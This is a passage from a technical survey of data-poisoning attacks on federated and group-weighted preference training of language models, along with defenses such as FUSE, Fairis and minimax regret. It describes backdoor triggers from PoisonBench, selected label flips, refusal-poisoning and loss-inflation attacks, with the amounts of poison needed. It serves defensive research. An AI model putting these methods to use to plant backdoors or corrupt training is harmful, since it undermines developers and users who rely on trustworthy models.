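| FedMGDA+ | 83.2% | 83.2% | 76.6% | 76.6% |

A model trained on the PhD records alone had an overall accuracy of 81.1%, the lowest this attack could cause. The attack did nearly two thirds of the possible damage with AFL and almost all of it with q = 5, so a client with 1.3% of the data largely controlled the training. Under AFL, a constant of 0.01 had no visible effect on overall accuracy, but 0.1 lowered it to 82.3%.

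The takeover reduced performance by only about two percentage points because a model of PhD incomes also works fairly well for everyone else. The takeover also hurt the client that carried it out, since 413 records are too few to train a good model even for PhDs. A client whose data conflicted with everyone else's could presumably do more harm, but the experiment didn't include one.

Hu and colleagues also tested a client that multiplies its loss by a constant, this time on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, which they split among 100 clients. Multiplying the loss also enlarges the gradient, so this attack can work even when the server doesn't use the losses. It affected every method that didn't rescale the gradients to a common length, and it harmed q-fair learning most.

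### Ignoring the level of the loss

FedMGDA+ resists added constants by looking at changes in loss instead of levels. At the start of each round it subtracts every client's current loss, so any constant cancels out. It then looks for the update that gives the client with the smallest improvement as large an improvement as possible. For small steps, this leads to an older procedure, the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which chooses the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

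d = Σ_i λ_i · g_i, with λ chosen to minimize the length of d

Here g_i is client i's gradient and λ_i is its weight. The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. If d is not zero, a small step against it lowers the loss of every participating client.

MGDA is sensitive to gradient length. If two clients send perpendicular gradients of lengths 1 and 3, the shorter one gets 90% of the weight. FedMGDA+ therefore rescales every gradient to length 1, which cancels any multiplication of the loss. It can also keep each weight within ε of a preset value, which limits how much any client can contribute.

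In the Adult experiment, the added constant had no effect on FedMGDA+, as the design guarantees, but FedMGDA+ was slightly less accurate on PhDs than AFL was without an attack. The settings listed for this test don't include ε, so it isn't clear whether the bound on weights affected the results.

MGDA's formula gives it a different weakness, which lets one attacker among ten clients stop the model from learning. Suppose the nine honest clients all send the same gradient g and the attacker sends −g. MGDA can then make the combined gradient zero by giving the attacker half of the weight. Rescaling the gradients doesn't help, because g and −g have the same length.

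In *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization*, Hu, Ho and Yu (2026) propose a variant called capped MGDA and report that it is robust in federated learning with an attacker. They derive it from CVaR, which averages the highest losses over a minimum share of clients and so limits any one client's weight. With a limit of 0.2, the attacker in the example could no longer stop training, and the combined gradient would keep 60% of its length. The bound in FedMGDA+ has the same effect if the preset weights are 0.1 and ε is 0.1.

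They also prove that a broad class of such methods converges to Pareto stationarity, a state in which no small step is certain to improve the model for every client. This guarantee doesn't prevent the veto, because if one client's gradient always opposes the others', every model is Pareto stationary, including an untrained one.

### When the server sees only the weighted update

In some q-fair systems, each client multiplies its update by its loss raised to the power q and sends the server only the product. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the server then cannot distinguish fair amplification from an attack. With q = 1, a client with a loss of 2 and an update of length 1 sends a message of length 2, and so does a client with a loss of 0.5 and an update of length 4. A long message may come from an honest client that the model serves badly, or from an attacker who has scaled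 up an ordinary update.

An earlier defense, H-nobs, discards the messages with the largest norms in each round. This removes many attackers, but also the high-loss clients that q-fair learning is supposed to help.

FUSE relies on a small set of trusted, labeled examples, 20 per class in the experiments. For each class, the server calculates the update that its trusted examples would produce. If honest clients differ only in their mix of classes, each client's message is a weighted sum of these class updates, with nonnegative weights that add up to the client's loss raised to the power q. Suppose a model has a loss of 1.6 on cats and 1.1 on dogs. A client with 80% cats and 20% dogs has a loss of 1.5, so with q = 1 its message should contain 1.2 times the cat update and 0.3 times the dog update.

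The server finds the blend that best fits each message and applies two tests. The scale test rejects messages whose blend amounts add up to more than 2.5 times the median. The structure test measures the share of each message that no blend can reproduce and rejects the messages with the largest shares until the server reaches a preset number of rejections.

In the main experiments, q was 1 and four malicious clients joined ten honest ones in each round. The table shows average accuracy on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would give 10%.

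| Attack | Plain q-fair learning | H-nobs | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 77.0% | 82.3% |
| Honest average, reversed | 76.5% | 12.2% | 79.3% |
| Honest average, reversed and tripled | no run finished | 57.1% | 80.6% |
| Random noise | 13.8% | 79.3% | 82.3% |
| Small coordinated shift (ALIE) | 63.4% | 35.7% | 77.7% |
| Tuned to stay near honest updates (Min-Max) | 14.8% | 42.9% | 82.2% |
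| Similar tuning with another distance rule (Min-Sum) | 14.1% | 20.2% | 82.2% |
| Enlarged copy of the highest-loss client's update | 43.5% | 77.0% | 81.1% |

Some averages for plain q-fair learning and H-nobs leave out runs that collapsed, so they make those methods look better than they were. If an attacker could pick the most damaging of the seven attacks for each run, FUSE's accuracy would average 73.9%, compared with 43.8% for FLTrust, the next best method in the comparison.

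The fall from 77% to about 14% is weak evidence about loss inflation. It comes from attackers who send noise or specially constructed updates, which can also ruin an unweighted average, and the experiments don't test the same attacks on one. The enlarged copy is much closer to loss inflation, because it looks like the message of a client with the same data and five times the loss. When four attackers send it, the copied client's update counts about 21 times as much as it otherwise would.

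That attack lowered average accuracy to 43.5%, though results differed greatly between runs. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, the same attack did no visible harm. Average accuracy was 65.8% with the attack and 63.8% without it. Giving far too much weight to one client's genuine data can therefore be very damaging or nearly harmless, depending on the data and the run.

FUSE also rejected far fewer messages from honest clients than H-nobs did. During the first 300 rounds on CIFAR-10, H-nobs rejected 35% of the messages from the highest-loss fifth of honest clients and caught 63% of the malicious ones, while FUSE rejected 0.2% and caught 98.7%. FUSE did worse on a set of news articles, where it rejected 9.7% of the high-loss honest messages and missed every message from the small coordinated shift.

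These results depend on telling FUSE how many attackers to expect. When Sun and colleagues told it to expect four and there were none, it rejected four of the ten honest clients in every round. Overall accuracy hardly suffered, but the highest-loss fifth of clients, which fair weighting should protect, kept only 53% to 79% of their weight.

An attacker who knows the two tests can pass them. Sun and colleagues built malicious messages that were valid blends of the class updates, with a plausible total. Partway through training, accuracy was 20.9%, compared with 54.1% without an attack. By the end, it was 65.6%, compared with 82.4%, so the model had recovered much of the lost accuracy but not all.

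On images, FUSE examines only the part of each update that affects the network's final layer, and a second attack exploited this. The attackers sent honest-looking values for that part and harmful values for the rest, and training collapsed. The 73.9% figure is therefore an average over the worst of seven standard attacks and does not set a lower limit on accuracy against an attacker who has studied the defense.

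### Giving unfair clients less weight

Some federated methods reverse the direction of the weighting, so that a bad score lowers a client's influence. Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, consider lenders that train a shared model, one of which tries to make it discriminate without losing accuracy. Each client reports a score F between 0 and 1. The score measures how much two demographic groups differ in the rate at which the client's model gives a positive decision to people who should get one. The server then sets

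weight of client k = (η − F_k) / Σ_j (η − F_j)

where η is slightly above 1, so that no client's weight falls to zero. With η = 1.01 and scores of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, the weights are 0.44, 0.44 and 0.11.

Trivedi and colleagues prove that a client's weight always falls as its score rises, and that the same holds for the combined weight of colluding clients. A client could make up for a low weight by sending a larger update, so the server also limits the length of every update. One of the researchers checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

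All of these guarantees assume that clients report their scores honestly. If the third client in the example reported 0 instead of 0.8, its weight would rise from 0.11 to 0.38, more than either honest client would have. Trivedi and colleagues call this their most serious limitation. Authenticating the messages wouldn't solve the problem, because a valid signature proves who sent a score but not that the score is correct.

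Fairis is partly a response to FairFed, which lowers a client's weight when its score is far from the average. An attacker can exploit FairFed without lying, by training a model whose bias matches the average. On a German credit dataset, this raised the attacker's weight only from 0.342 to 0.349. The honest clients there had scores of zero, so the attacker had to give up about four fifths of the bias it could otherwise reach. On two other datasets, the attacker never matched the average.

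Even with honest reports, Fairis lowered the attacker's weight on some datasets but not others. In tests with three clients, where an equal share was 0.333, it reduced the attacker's weight to 0.198 on a Taiwanese credit dataset. This attacker's accuracy was within a percentage point of its level without the attack. On Adult, an attacker of the same strength got 0.335, slightly more than an equal share, because the honest clients' models were so unfair that the attacker didn't stand out. On the Taiwanese data, reducing the attacker's weight didn't make the honest clients' models clearly fairer.

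A central trainer would meet the honesty assumption automatically, because it computes every score itself. But lowering a group's weight as its preference loss rises would reduce the influence of the groups that the model fits worst, whereas GR-DPO is meant to increase it. The failure on Adult would probably also recur in preference training when honest groups disagree a great deal with each other, because a group with contradictory labels wouldn't look unusual.

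### What a preference attacker must do instead

In centralized preference training, the developer computes each group's loss from the labels, so an attacker can't simply add a constant to it. The nearest equivalent is to add contradictory pairs, which also raise the loss without changing the gradient as long as the model stays indifferent between the two responses.

In the worked example, suppose the model has reached a loss of 0.293 on the small group's 200 honest pairs. An attacker who adds 67 contradictory pairs raises the group's average loss by 0.1, the size of the constant that noticeably lowered AFL's accuracy on Adult. The number of pairs comes from the loss formula. The comparison with AFL is rough because the two methods adjust their weights differently and the models and data have little in common.

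Contradictory pairs are a weaker way to inflate loss than a false report. A federated client can add any constant to the loss it reports, whereas evenly split labels can't raise the group's average loss above 0.693 unless training on other data pushes the model away from indifference. The pairs also take up part of the weight they bring to the group, here a quarter of its total, and they remain in the dataset, where the trainer can read them.

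However, they would defeat part of the FedMGDA+ defense, which relies on the inflated loss being false. A group with evenly split labels has a gradient of zero at the start of training. MGDA can then minimize the combined gradient's length by giving that group all the weight, in which case the model never begins to learn. Rescaling might make matters worse in practice, because a slight imbalance of labels in one batch would produce a tiny gradient that the method then scales up to full length. Only the bound on weights would still limit the damage. Nobody seems to have tested FedMGDA+ on such data, so this too is derived from the formulas.

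The problem that FUSE addresses mostly disappears in central training, because the trainer can see the loss and the gradient separately. This helps the trainer distinguish some groups, since the gradients from a consistent minority's labels point the same way, whereas those from contradictory labels cancel out. But the trainer can't use the gradient to tell malicious contradictions from honest ones.

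Monitoring the loss over time has the same limitation. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu, 2026) lowers the weight of any client whose reported loss jumps or stays high without changing. A group with evenly split labels would probably trigger this rule whether or not its members were honest.

The evidence for the method is also thin. When one client manipulated its reported loss, accuracy was 84% with the method and 41% with FedAvg, but the test used only five clients, 20 rounds and MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits. FedAvg doesn't use reported losses to set weights, so a false report alone shouldn't harm it, and the paper doesn't explain why its accuracy fell so far.

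An attacker could use both methods against federated preference training. A client could report a false loss, and the server would not be able to see the labels that might reveal contradictory pairs.

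## How much poisoned preference data changes a model

Extra weight helps an attacker only if the poison would be too weak without it. Several teams have measured how much poisoned data it takes to change a model under ordinary preference training, where every pair counts equally. Their results range from 0.5% of the data to half of it, depending mainly on whether the attack uses a trigger and how much honest data contradicts the poisoned pairs.

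### Backdoors

A backdoor in a language model changes its answers only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The attacker has to edit prompts as well as labels to plant a backdoor, and someone has to use the trigger later to activate it.

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 21 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They altered 3% of HH-RLHF, a public set of preference pairs from Anthropic, and trained each model on it with DPO. In the altered pairs, the prompt ended with the trigger "What do you think?" and the preferred response mentioned a target such as Tesla or Starbucks. On average over four targets, the trigger raised the share of answers that mentioned the target by less than one percentage point on the most resistant model and by 82 points on the most vulnerable. Most models behaved almost normally without the trigger. Larger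 models weren't reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the increase was 8 points for the smallest model and 78 for the largest.

The choice of trigger can matter as much as the model. When 3% of the data was poisoned to target Tesla, the trigger "What do you think?" raised mentions of Tesla by 6 points on Llama-3-8b, while "SUDO" raised them by 97 points.

Fu and colleagues also varied the poison share from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the mention rate rose roughly in a straight line. For mentions of Trump on their most vulnerable model, Qwen-1.5-14b, the fitted line is

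log(mention rate) = 182.42 · r − 5.82

where r is the poison's share of the data, written as a fraction. The line gives the following mention rates.

| Poison share | Mention rate from the fitted line |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 11% |
| 3% | 71% |

The paper concludes that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can change a model substantially. Its line suggests otherwise, since a share of 0.1% has almost no effect and most of the change comes between 2% and 3%. The effect must level off soon after that, because the line passes 100% at a share of 3.2%. Such a steep curve would help an attacker who could multiply the effect of a small share.

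An attacker can also poison fewer pairs by choosing them carefully. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* on the 42,537 HH-RLHF pairs that teach models to avoid harmful answers. They added a trigger to some prompts and reversed the labels on those pairs. When they picked pairs at random, they needed to poison 4% to 5% of the data. They then trained a model on clean data and poisoned the pairs with the largest margins, which that model would fit worst once the labels were reversed. Poisoning 0.5% of the data this way, or about 212 pairs, was enough on Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the triggered answers at 3.42 out of 5, compared with 3.43 when 4% was poisoned at random and 2.26 when 0.5% was.

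Poisoning the selected 0.5% of pairs scored somewhat lower than poisoning a random 4% on a second measure, which is based on a reward model. On Mistral 7B, this score almost tripled when the selected share rose from 0.5% to 1%, so 0.5% isn't a general threshold. Selecting the pairs also requires access to a similar model. The top 0.5% of pairs for Mistral and Gemma overlapped by 22%, but those for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with either.

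### Changes to ordinary answers

Without a trigger, the same researchers needed far more poisoned data. On Mistral 7B, flipping a selected 25% of the labels did about as much harm as flipping a random 50%. Flipping half the labels at random leaves them with no information about which answer is safer, so the harm is roughly the same as if the trainer had skipped the safety data. Pathmanathan and colleagues consider a 25% attack impractical.

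Other attacks have changed ordinary answers with much less poison. Baumgärtner and colleagues injected pairs whose preferred responses praised or criticized one of six targets, including Coca Cola, Pfizer and refugees. These pairs made up 1% of one preference dataset and 4.6% of another. The researchers tested each target with both tones on both datasets, for 24 attacks in total. They counted an attack as successful if at least 10% of answers mentioned the target in the intended tone and that share was rising, and 18 attacks succeeded. In 10 of the 12 attacks with a positive tone, at least 95% of answers praised the target, even when the question was unrelated.

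Those attacks had two advantages that an attacker on GR-DPO might lack. First, Baumgärtner and colleagues also poisoned the example answers that the model learned to imitate before preference training. They estimate that poisoning only the reward model would probably work only if the model already mentioned the target in more than about 5% of its answers. Second, they used Best-of-N training, which samples 32 answers to each prompt, keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, and trains the language model on it. Over three rounds this amplified the poison, because the poisoned reward model kept giving the highest scores to answers that mentioned the target. The experiments used FLAN-T5 XXL, a language model with 11 billion parameters, and didn't include DPO.

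RankPoison, a 2023 attack, flips preference labels to make a model write longer answers. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) reran it with DPO and 5% of the labels flipped. On HH-RLHF, answers became 55% longer for Phi-3.5-mini, 108% for Llama-2-7b and 163% for Llama-2-13b. On another safety dataset, they became 25% to 44% longer. Of these tests, this one is closest to GR-DPO's setting because it used DPO and poisoned the data only by flipping preference labels, without a trigger.

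The attacks that needed 5% or less probably worked because little honest data opposed them. Few honest pairs penalize praise for Coca Cola, and few favor an answer because it is short. An attacker who wants harmful answers has to overcome thousands of honest pairs that train the model to do the opposite. If this explanation is right, an attacker who wants to promote a product may not need group weights, while one who wants to undo safety training would need much more weight.

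### Averaging over clients does not reliably dilute poison

In federated training, ordinary averaging can fail to protect a model even when 90% of contributors are honest. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) trained Llama2-7B with FedAvg on question-and-answer examples. The malicious clients held examples in which the model refuses harmless questions about a chosen group, such as men, lawyers or the Democratic Party. With 10% of clients malicious, the final model refused 58.75% of questions about the targets and fewer than 10% of other questions. When the malicious clients also changed their local loss to emphasize refusals, the refusal rate for questions about the targets rose to 66.25%.

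These figures show some sign of dilution compared with the paper's centralized tests, where 2% poisoned data produced 68% refusal. The comparison is rough because the tests used different training schedules. The experiment also used supervised training, in which a model learns to copy an answer, so it is only indirect evidence about preference labels.

Al Mamun and colleagues suggest that refusals are easy to teach because safety training has already taught the model to refuse some questions. They measure the cost of a change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If a model currently refuses a question with probability p, the smallest change that raises this to α costs

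α · log(α/p) + (1 − α) · log((1 − α)/(1 − p))

Raising the probability of a refusal from 1% to 90% requires a KL divergence of at least 3.8 nats from the original model. Raising the probability of an answer from one in a million to 90% requires at least 12.1 nats, about three times as much. KL divergence measures the change in a model's output, not the amount of poisoned data needed to produce it, but these figures are consistent with the estimate by Baumgärtner and colleagues that attacks work better on targets the model already mentions.

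Narrower attacks can also need less poisoned data. In centralized training, making a model refuse every question about the Democratic Party took about 2% poisoned data. Making it refuse only questions about the party's healthcare policy took 0.2%, and the model then refused 73% of them. An attacker with a small declared group could similarly reduce the amount needed by targeting a narrow subject.

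### How many injected pairs a target needs

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) ask in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* how many pairs an attacker must add to make training produce a particular model. Their theory assumes a linear model, in which fixed features describe each response and training changes only the weight on each feature. It also assumes that the attacker knows the whole setup and can write a pair of responses with any desired difference in features. These assumptions favor the attacker, since nobody can write text to exact numerical specifications.

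Their version of DPO also adds a penalty, (λ/2) · ‖θ − θ_ref‖², that pulls the parameters θ back toward those of the reference copy. If there is no honest data and the attacker wants the parameters θ_target, the number of pairs required is about

λ · ‖θ_target − θ_ref‖² / 0.278

The constant arises because DPO gives less weight to pairs that it already fits. A poisoned pair with margin m in the direction of its label pulls on the parameters with strength σ(−m), so it contributes m · σ(−m) toward holding them in place. This product peaks at 0.278, when m is about 1.28. It is lower at smaller margins because the parameters have moved less along that pair's direction, and it falls at larger margins because the pair's pull becomes very weak. With λ = 1 and a distance of 10, the attacker needs about 360 pairs, and doubling the distance quadruples the number of pairs needed.

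Honest data can also work against the attack. By the same calculation, if the target gives an honest pair a margin of 3 in the wrong direction, that pair contributes 3 · σ(3), or 2.86, against the attacker. Offsetting it takes about ten poisoned pairs of the best design, or about 20 that copy the same comparison with the label reversed. An honest pair whose features are unrelated to the target contributes nothing. In this model, the number of poisoned pairs needed therefore depends on how much honest data opposes the attack, and adding honest data on other subjects doesn't increase it.

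Nika and colleagues show that an attacker can succeed with a number of pairs that grows linearly with the honest dataset. They don't show that the attacker needs that many, although Yang and colleagues summarize the work that way. Nika and colleagues' lower bound for DPO subtracts the size of the honest dataset, so it falls to zero as that dataset grows and no longer rules out a very small attack.

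They also compare DPO with RLHF and find that DPO becomes relatively harder to poison as the target moves away from the reference copy. Part of this advantage comes from how they set up the penalty. If both methods use the same features, the reward parameters that produce a given policy are β times the required change in DPO's parameters. Applying the same λ to both therefore makes DPO look 1/β² times as hard to poison when there is no honest data (100 times at β = 0.1). DPO is usually trained without this penalty, in which case the lower bound is zero.

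DPO shows no clear advantage over RLHF in experiments either. Pathmanathan and colleagues report that backdoor attacks on randomly chosen pairs had to poison about 4% to 5% of the preference data under both methods. Attacks on DPO needed much less poisoned data when they targeted influential pairs, while an earlier study that selected pairs by their difference in reward found no such gain with RLHF. They suspect that learning a reward before a policy makes RLHF more resistant to selected poison.

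### The cheapest set of label flips

An attacker who can only flip labels has fewer options, but several sets of flips may produce the same model. Kusaka and colleagues work out how to find the smallest such set. They start with a reward model that is linear in fixed features. The labels affect the best-fit model only through the sum, over all comparisons, of each label times the difference in features between the two responses. Two sets of labels with the same sum therefore train the same reward model.

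Suppose the only feature is length, and three preferred responses are longer than their rejected ones by 1, 1 and 2 units. Flipping the first two labels changes the sum of these differences by as much as flipping only the third, so an attacker who had planned two flips needs only one. With thousands of features, finding the fewest flips that have the same effect becomes a linear program, an optimization problem that standard software can solve.

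The reduction in label changes is largest when the dataset has many more pairs than the model has features. In tests on artificial data, it appeared once there were about five times as many pairs as features. Kusaka and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, adding features can't reduce the label changes an attack needs. The theory assumes that the attacker can adjust label probabilities continuously, as if many people had labeled each pair, and that the trainer finds the exact best fit.

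They then applied the method to the RankPoison flips and trained whole language models with DPO, which the linear theory doesn't cover. On HH-RLHF, with 160,800 pairs, the method removed between 20% and 30% of the flips, but the attack became weaker. On Phi-3.5-mini, with 30% fewer flips, the length increase fell from 55% to 27%, so the effect per flip was smaller. On the other safety dataset, with 73,907 pairs, the method removed 8% to 13% of the flips and usually kept most of the effect.

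On a third dataset, with about 3,000 training pairs, the method removed no flips because the models had more features than pairs. Similarly, an attacker who can flip labels only within a small declared group, such as the 309 Chinese pairs in the survey data, would probably find no smaller set of flips with exactly the same effect on a model with thousands of features. The attacker could still find more damaging flips by selecting carefully, but the redundancy that Kusaka and colleagues exploit exists mainly in large datasets.

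### When no attack of a given size can work

Yang and colleagues study label flips on DPO itself, again with a linear model. Their main result is that flipping a label changes the gradient by the same amount whatever the model's current parameters are. The pair's gradient is weighted by σ(−m) before the flip and by σ(m), in the opposite direction, after it. These weights add up to 1, so the change is β times the difference in the responses' features.

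To make training end at a chosen target, an attacker must therefore find flips whose fixed changes to the gradient cancel the clean data's gradient at that target. If the clean data's gradient there has length G and every response's feature vector has length at most 1, the attacker needs at least G/(2β) flips. With G = 1 and β = 0.1, that is at least five flips.

This bound assumes that every flip changes the gradient in the same useful direction. Yang and colleagues prove a stronger result for data in which the changes point in different directions. If B is the length of the largest change and μ is the greatest similarity between any two of them, from 0 for perpendicular changes to 1 for parallel ones, then no set of K flips can cancel the gradient exactly when

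G² > B² · (K + μ · K · (K − 1))

With G = 1, B = 0.2 and μ = 0.1, this rules out every attack with up to 11 flips, but with μ = 1 it rules out only those with up to four. A diverse dataset can therefore protect against attacks, while near-duplicate pairs make them easier.

These certificates hold for any method of choosing the flips, but only for one target at a time. A trainer would need to specify the attacker's goal and know the clean gradient at that target. Failing the test doesn't mean an attack exists. The experiments are also narrower than the theorem. In one, the researchers chose seven flips among 50 real preference pairs, calculated the target they would produce, and checked whether two search methods could recover them. Both did, and the retrained policy ended at a distance of 0.012 from the target and 0.224 from the clean policy. This shows that the searches work when a small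 attack exists, but it doesn't show how often one exists for a goal an attacker would care about.

Pathmanathan and colleagues found that smaller values of β made Llama 2 more vulnerable in their backdoor tests. This is compatible with the formula for the minimum number of flips, even though a smaller β makes each flip change the gradient less. A smaller β also weakens the gradients from honest pairs, so G doesn't stay fixed, and it allows the model to move further from the reference copy for the same margin.

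### From a share of the data to a share of the objective

All of these results assume that a pair's influence depends only on its share of the data. Under GR-DPO, it also depends on the weight of the pair's group. A group with 2% of the data and a weight of 0.20 makes up 20% of the objective, so each of its pairs has a leverage of 10. If 30 poisoned pairs in a dataset of 10,000 belonged to that group, they would make up 0.3% of the data but 3% of the objective. On the fitted line for Qwen-1.5-14b, a share of 0.3% corresponds to a mention rate of 0.5%, and a share of 3% corresponds to a rate of 71%.

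In a linear model with fixed group weights, this conversion is exact. Multiplying a pair's loss by ten has the same effect on the objective as including the pair ten times, and Nika and colleagues prove that the best attack can consist entirely of identical pairs. For a clean gradient of the same length, a flip with a leverage of 10 also has the same effect as ten ordinary flips, so the minimum number of flips in the example above falls from five to one.

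The theorem by Yang and colleagues doesn't hold with adaptive weights, because flipping one preference label also changes the gradient from every other pair in the group. The effect of a flip is no longer a fixed amount, so certificates calculated for plain DPO don't apply. In a group with 2% of the data, a flip could count for up to 50 times as much as it does in those certificates.

Applying the measured thresholds to a language model trained with GR-DPO is an extrapolation. The first problem is that contradictory pairs use up some of the attacker's limited number of poisoned pairs. They keep the group's weight high but don't push the model toward the attacker's answer, as directional pairs do. The table compares two ways to use 200 poisoned pairs that make up an entire group in a dataset of 10,000. It shows the directional pairs' share of the training objective at different group weights.

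| Attacker's 200 pairs | Plain DPO | Weight 0.20 | Weight 0.67 | Weight 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All directional | 2% | 20% | 67% | 93% |
| 40 directional, 160 contradictory | 0.4% | 4% | 13% | 19% |

As in the toy model, the mixed group is the one likely to reach the higher weights. It starts at only 4%, which is twice what the attacker would get under plain DPO by making all 200 pairs directional. Most of the gain from contradictory pairs comes later, if the group's weight keeps rising.

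Taken at face value, the second row implies that an attacker could make a narrow change, such as getting the model to praise a product, from the start, though 2% of directional pairs might achieve that under plain DPO anyway. Undoing safety training took a selected 25% of the data, and the poisoned share of this mixture stays below that even at a group weight of 0.93. Group weights should therefore matter most to attackers who control well under 1% of the data and want a narrow change, or who control a whole group and can keep its weight high for a long time.

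The second problem is repetition. Forty pairs with a leverage of 10 have the same total weight as 400 ordinary pairs, but they contain only 40 texts. This makes no difference to a linear model with fixed features. But a neural network can memorize 40 texts without changing its answers to other questions, while 400 varied examples are more likely to change its general behavior. The number of poisoned images also seemed to matter more than their leverage in the image experiments by Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues.

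The backdoor tests on Llama 2 also suggest that repeating poisoned examples can't fully replace adding more of them. With 0.5% random poison, increasing the number of passes over the data from two to five raised the harmfulness rating only from 1.99 to 2.26. With 4%, the same increase raised it from 2.45 to 3.43. These tests don't measure leverage directly, because extra passes repeat the honest pairs as well.

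No published study seems to have changed only a group's weight while keeping its poisoned preference pairs the same. So if poisoned pairs make up 0.3% of the data but 3% of the training objective, it's unknown whether their effect is closer to that of poisoning 0.3% of the data or 3%.

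## Defenses that change how group weights are set

A trainer can change GR-DPO's weighting rule without inspecting any labels, by comparing each group's loss with the lowest loss it could reach, limiting the weight a group can gain, ignoring the worst-fitted pairs, or averaging losses differently within groups than across them. Nobody seems to have tested any of these changes against contradictory pairs in preference training, so the figures for GR-DPO below are calculated from the formulas.

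### Weighting by regret

A group's regret is its loss minus the lowest loss that any model could reach on its data:

regret_g(π) = L_g(π) − min_π′ L_g(π′)

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) proposes minimizing the highest regret instead of the highest loss. In its simplest example, a model must choose either 0.3 or 0.6 as a single estimate for two groups of numbers. Every number in the first group is 0.1. In the second group, half the numbers are 0 and half are 1, so any estimate has an average squared error of at least 0.25 on that group.

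| Estimate | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Regret, group 1 | Regret, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

Worst-group training picks 0.6 because its highest loss is 0.26 instead of 0.29. This choice lowers the loss by 0.03 in a group whose error is almost all noise, but makes the error in the first group much larger. Minimax regret picks 0.3 because its worst regret is 0.03 instead of 0.21.

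A group of contradictory pairs resembles the second group. To use regret in GR-DPO, the trainer would subtract each group's loss floor from its loss before updating its weight. An evenly split group has zero regret while the model is indifferent, so the update does not raise its weight. If the other groups in the five-group example have a floor of zero and a loss of 0.293, the contradictory group's weight falls from 0.20 to about 0.01 over 1,000 steps, whereas it rises to 0.93 under the original rule.

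This protection weakens when other groups have strong views on the contested comparison. If their data moves the margin to 2, for example, the split labels have a regret of 0.43. An attacker could therefore regain some weight by submitting both answers to questions that everyone else agrees on.

In *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024) tested regret on the celebrity photographs, where the groups combine hair color and sex. They replaced the labels on half of the images in the two large dark-haired groups with coin flips, which makes about a quarter of the labels in those groups wrong. They measured how far each group's accuracy fell short of what was achievable for that group.

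| Group | Shortfall, group DRO | Shortfall, minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| Dark-haired women (noisy) | 3.63 | 3.63 |
| Dark-haired men (noisy) | 2.80 | 4.01 |
| Blond women | 14.56 | 6.77 |
| Blond men | 28.89 | 10.00 |

The shortfalls are in percentage points. Group DRO reduced performance on the two clean groups, including blond men, the smallest group. Without the added noise, both methods had a worst shortfall of 10.00 points, so using regret did not worsen that measure. These results are direct evidence that regret helps when noise is uneven across groups. However, the noise was random and in the large groups, whereas the attack puts deliberately chosen labels in a small one.

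Directional pairs still gain weight, because a model could fit them perfectly and their regret therefore equals their loss. Using regret can even help an attacker who relies on them. In the earlier toy model with many questions, honest disagreement added 0.249 to the majority's loss, which stopped an attacker with only directional pairs at a margin of −1.14. Regret subtracts that 0.249 as unavoidable, so the majority appears well served until the model has moved much further toward the attacker's answer, and the margin settles at about −2.82.

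Agarwal and Zhang also give a case where minimax regret seems to make the worse choice. Model X has a loss of 0 on group 1 and 1 on group 2. Model Y has losses of 0.5 and 0.9, and model Z has losses of just over 0.5 and 0.4. Worst-group training picks Z, which is far better than Y for group 2 and barely worse for group 1. Minimax regret picks Y because it compares each model's loss on group 1 with that of X, a model nobody would use for both groups.

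### Estimating the achievable loss

The trainer has to estimate each group's floor from data, and a small group provides little. Agarwal and Zhang prove that the extra regret from training on n examples is at most of order B/√n, where B is the largest factor by which reweighting can multiply an example's probability. For declared groups, B is N/N_g for the smallest group. With 10,000 pairs and a smallest group of 2%, B/√n is 50/100, or 0.5, ignoring constants. That is close to 0.693, the highest floor a group can have under DPO.

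For known groups, Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, first train a separate model on each group and record its loss. They then subtract that loss from the shared model's loss on the same group during training. Their convergence proof requires a smooth, strongly convex loss, which a language model doesn't have.

An attacker could exploit the first step by giving conflicting labels to paraphrases of the same prompt. A large model trained on 200 pairs alone may memorize these labels, and the trainer would then record a floor near zero. The shared model has not memorized them yet, so nearly all of its 0.693 loss counts as regret and the attack works as before. Exact copies with opposite labels don't have this effect.

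Measuring the floor on held-out pairs avoids the memorization but adds noise. If a trainer holds out 20 pairs from a group whose members agree 75% of the time, even a perfectly calibrated model's average loss on those pairs has a standard error of about 0.11. The trainer subtracts the same estimate at every step, so the error compounds. With η = 0.01, an error of that size changes the group's relative weight by a factor of almost three over 1,000 steps.

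Training the separate models also takes time. In the test on photographs, group DRO took 4 hours 49 minutes, while minimax regret took 5 hours 2 minutes plus almost seven and a half hours to train the four single-group models.

Hastings and colleagues propose avoiding those models by using a second network to search for a weighting of the examples under which the main model's errors don't average out to zero. Random label noise averages out under any weighting the second network can choose, so the search doesn't detect it. They prove that, with squared loss, this method is equivalent to minimax regret if the second network is flexible enough. It took about seven and a half hours in total. Its worst shortfall matched minimax regret's on the noisy photographs, but on the original photographs it was 13.33 points, compared with 10.00 for minimax regret.

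### Capping leverage

A trainer can also leave the loss alone and limit what it buys. If no pair may count more than c times as much as under plain training, each group's weight must satisfy

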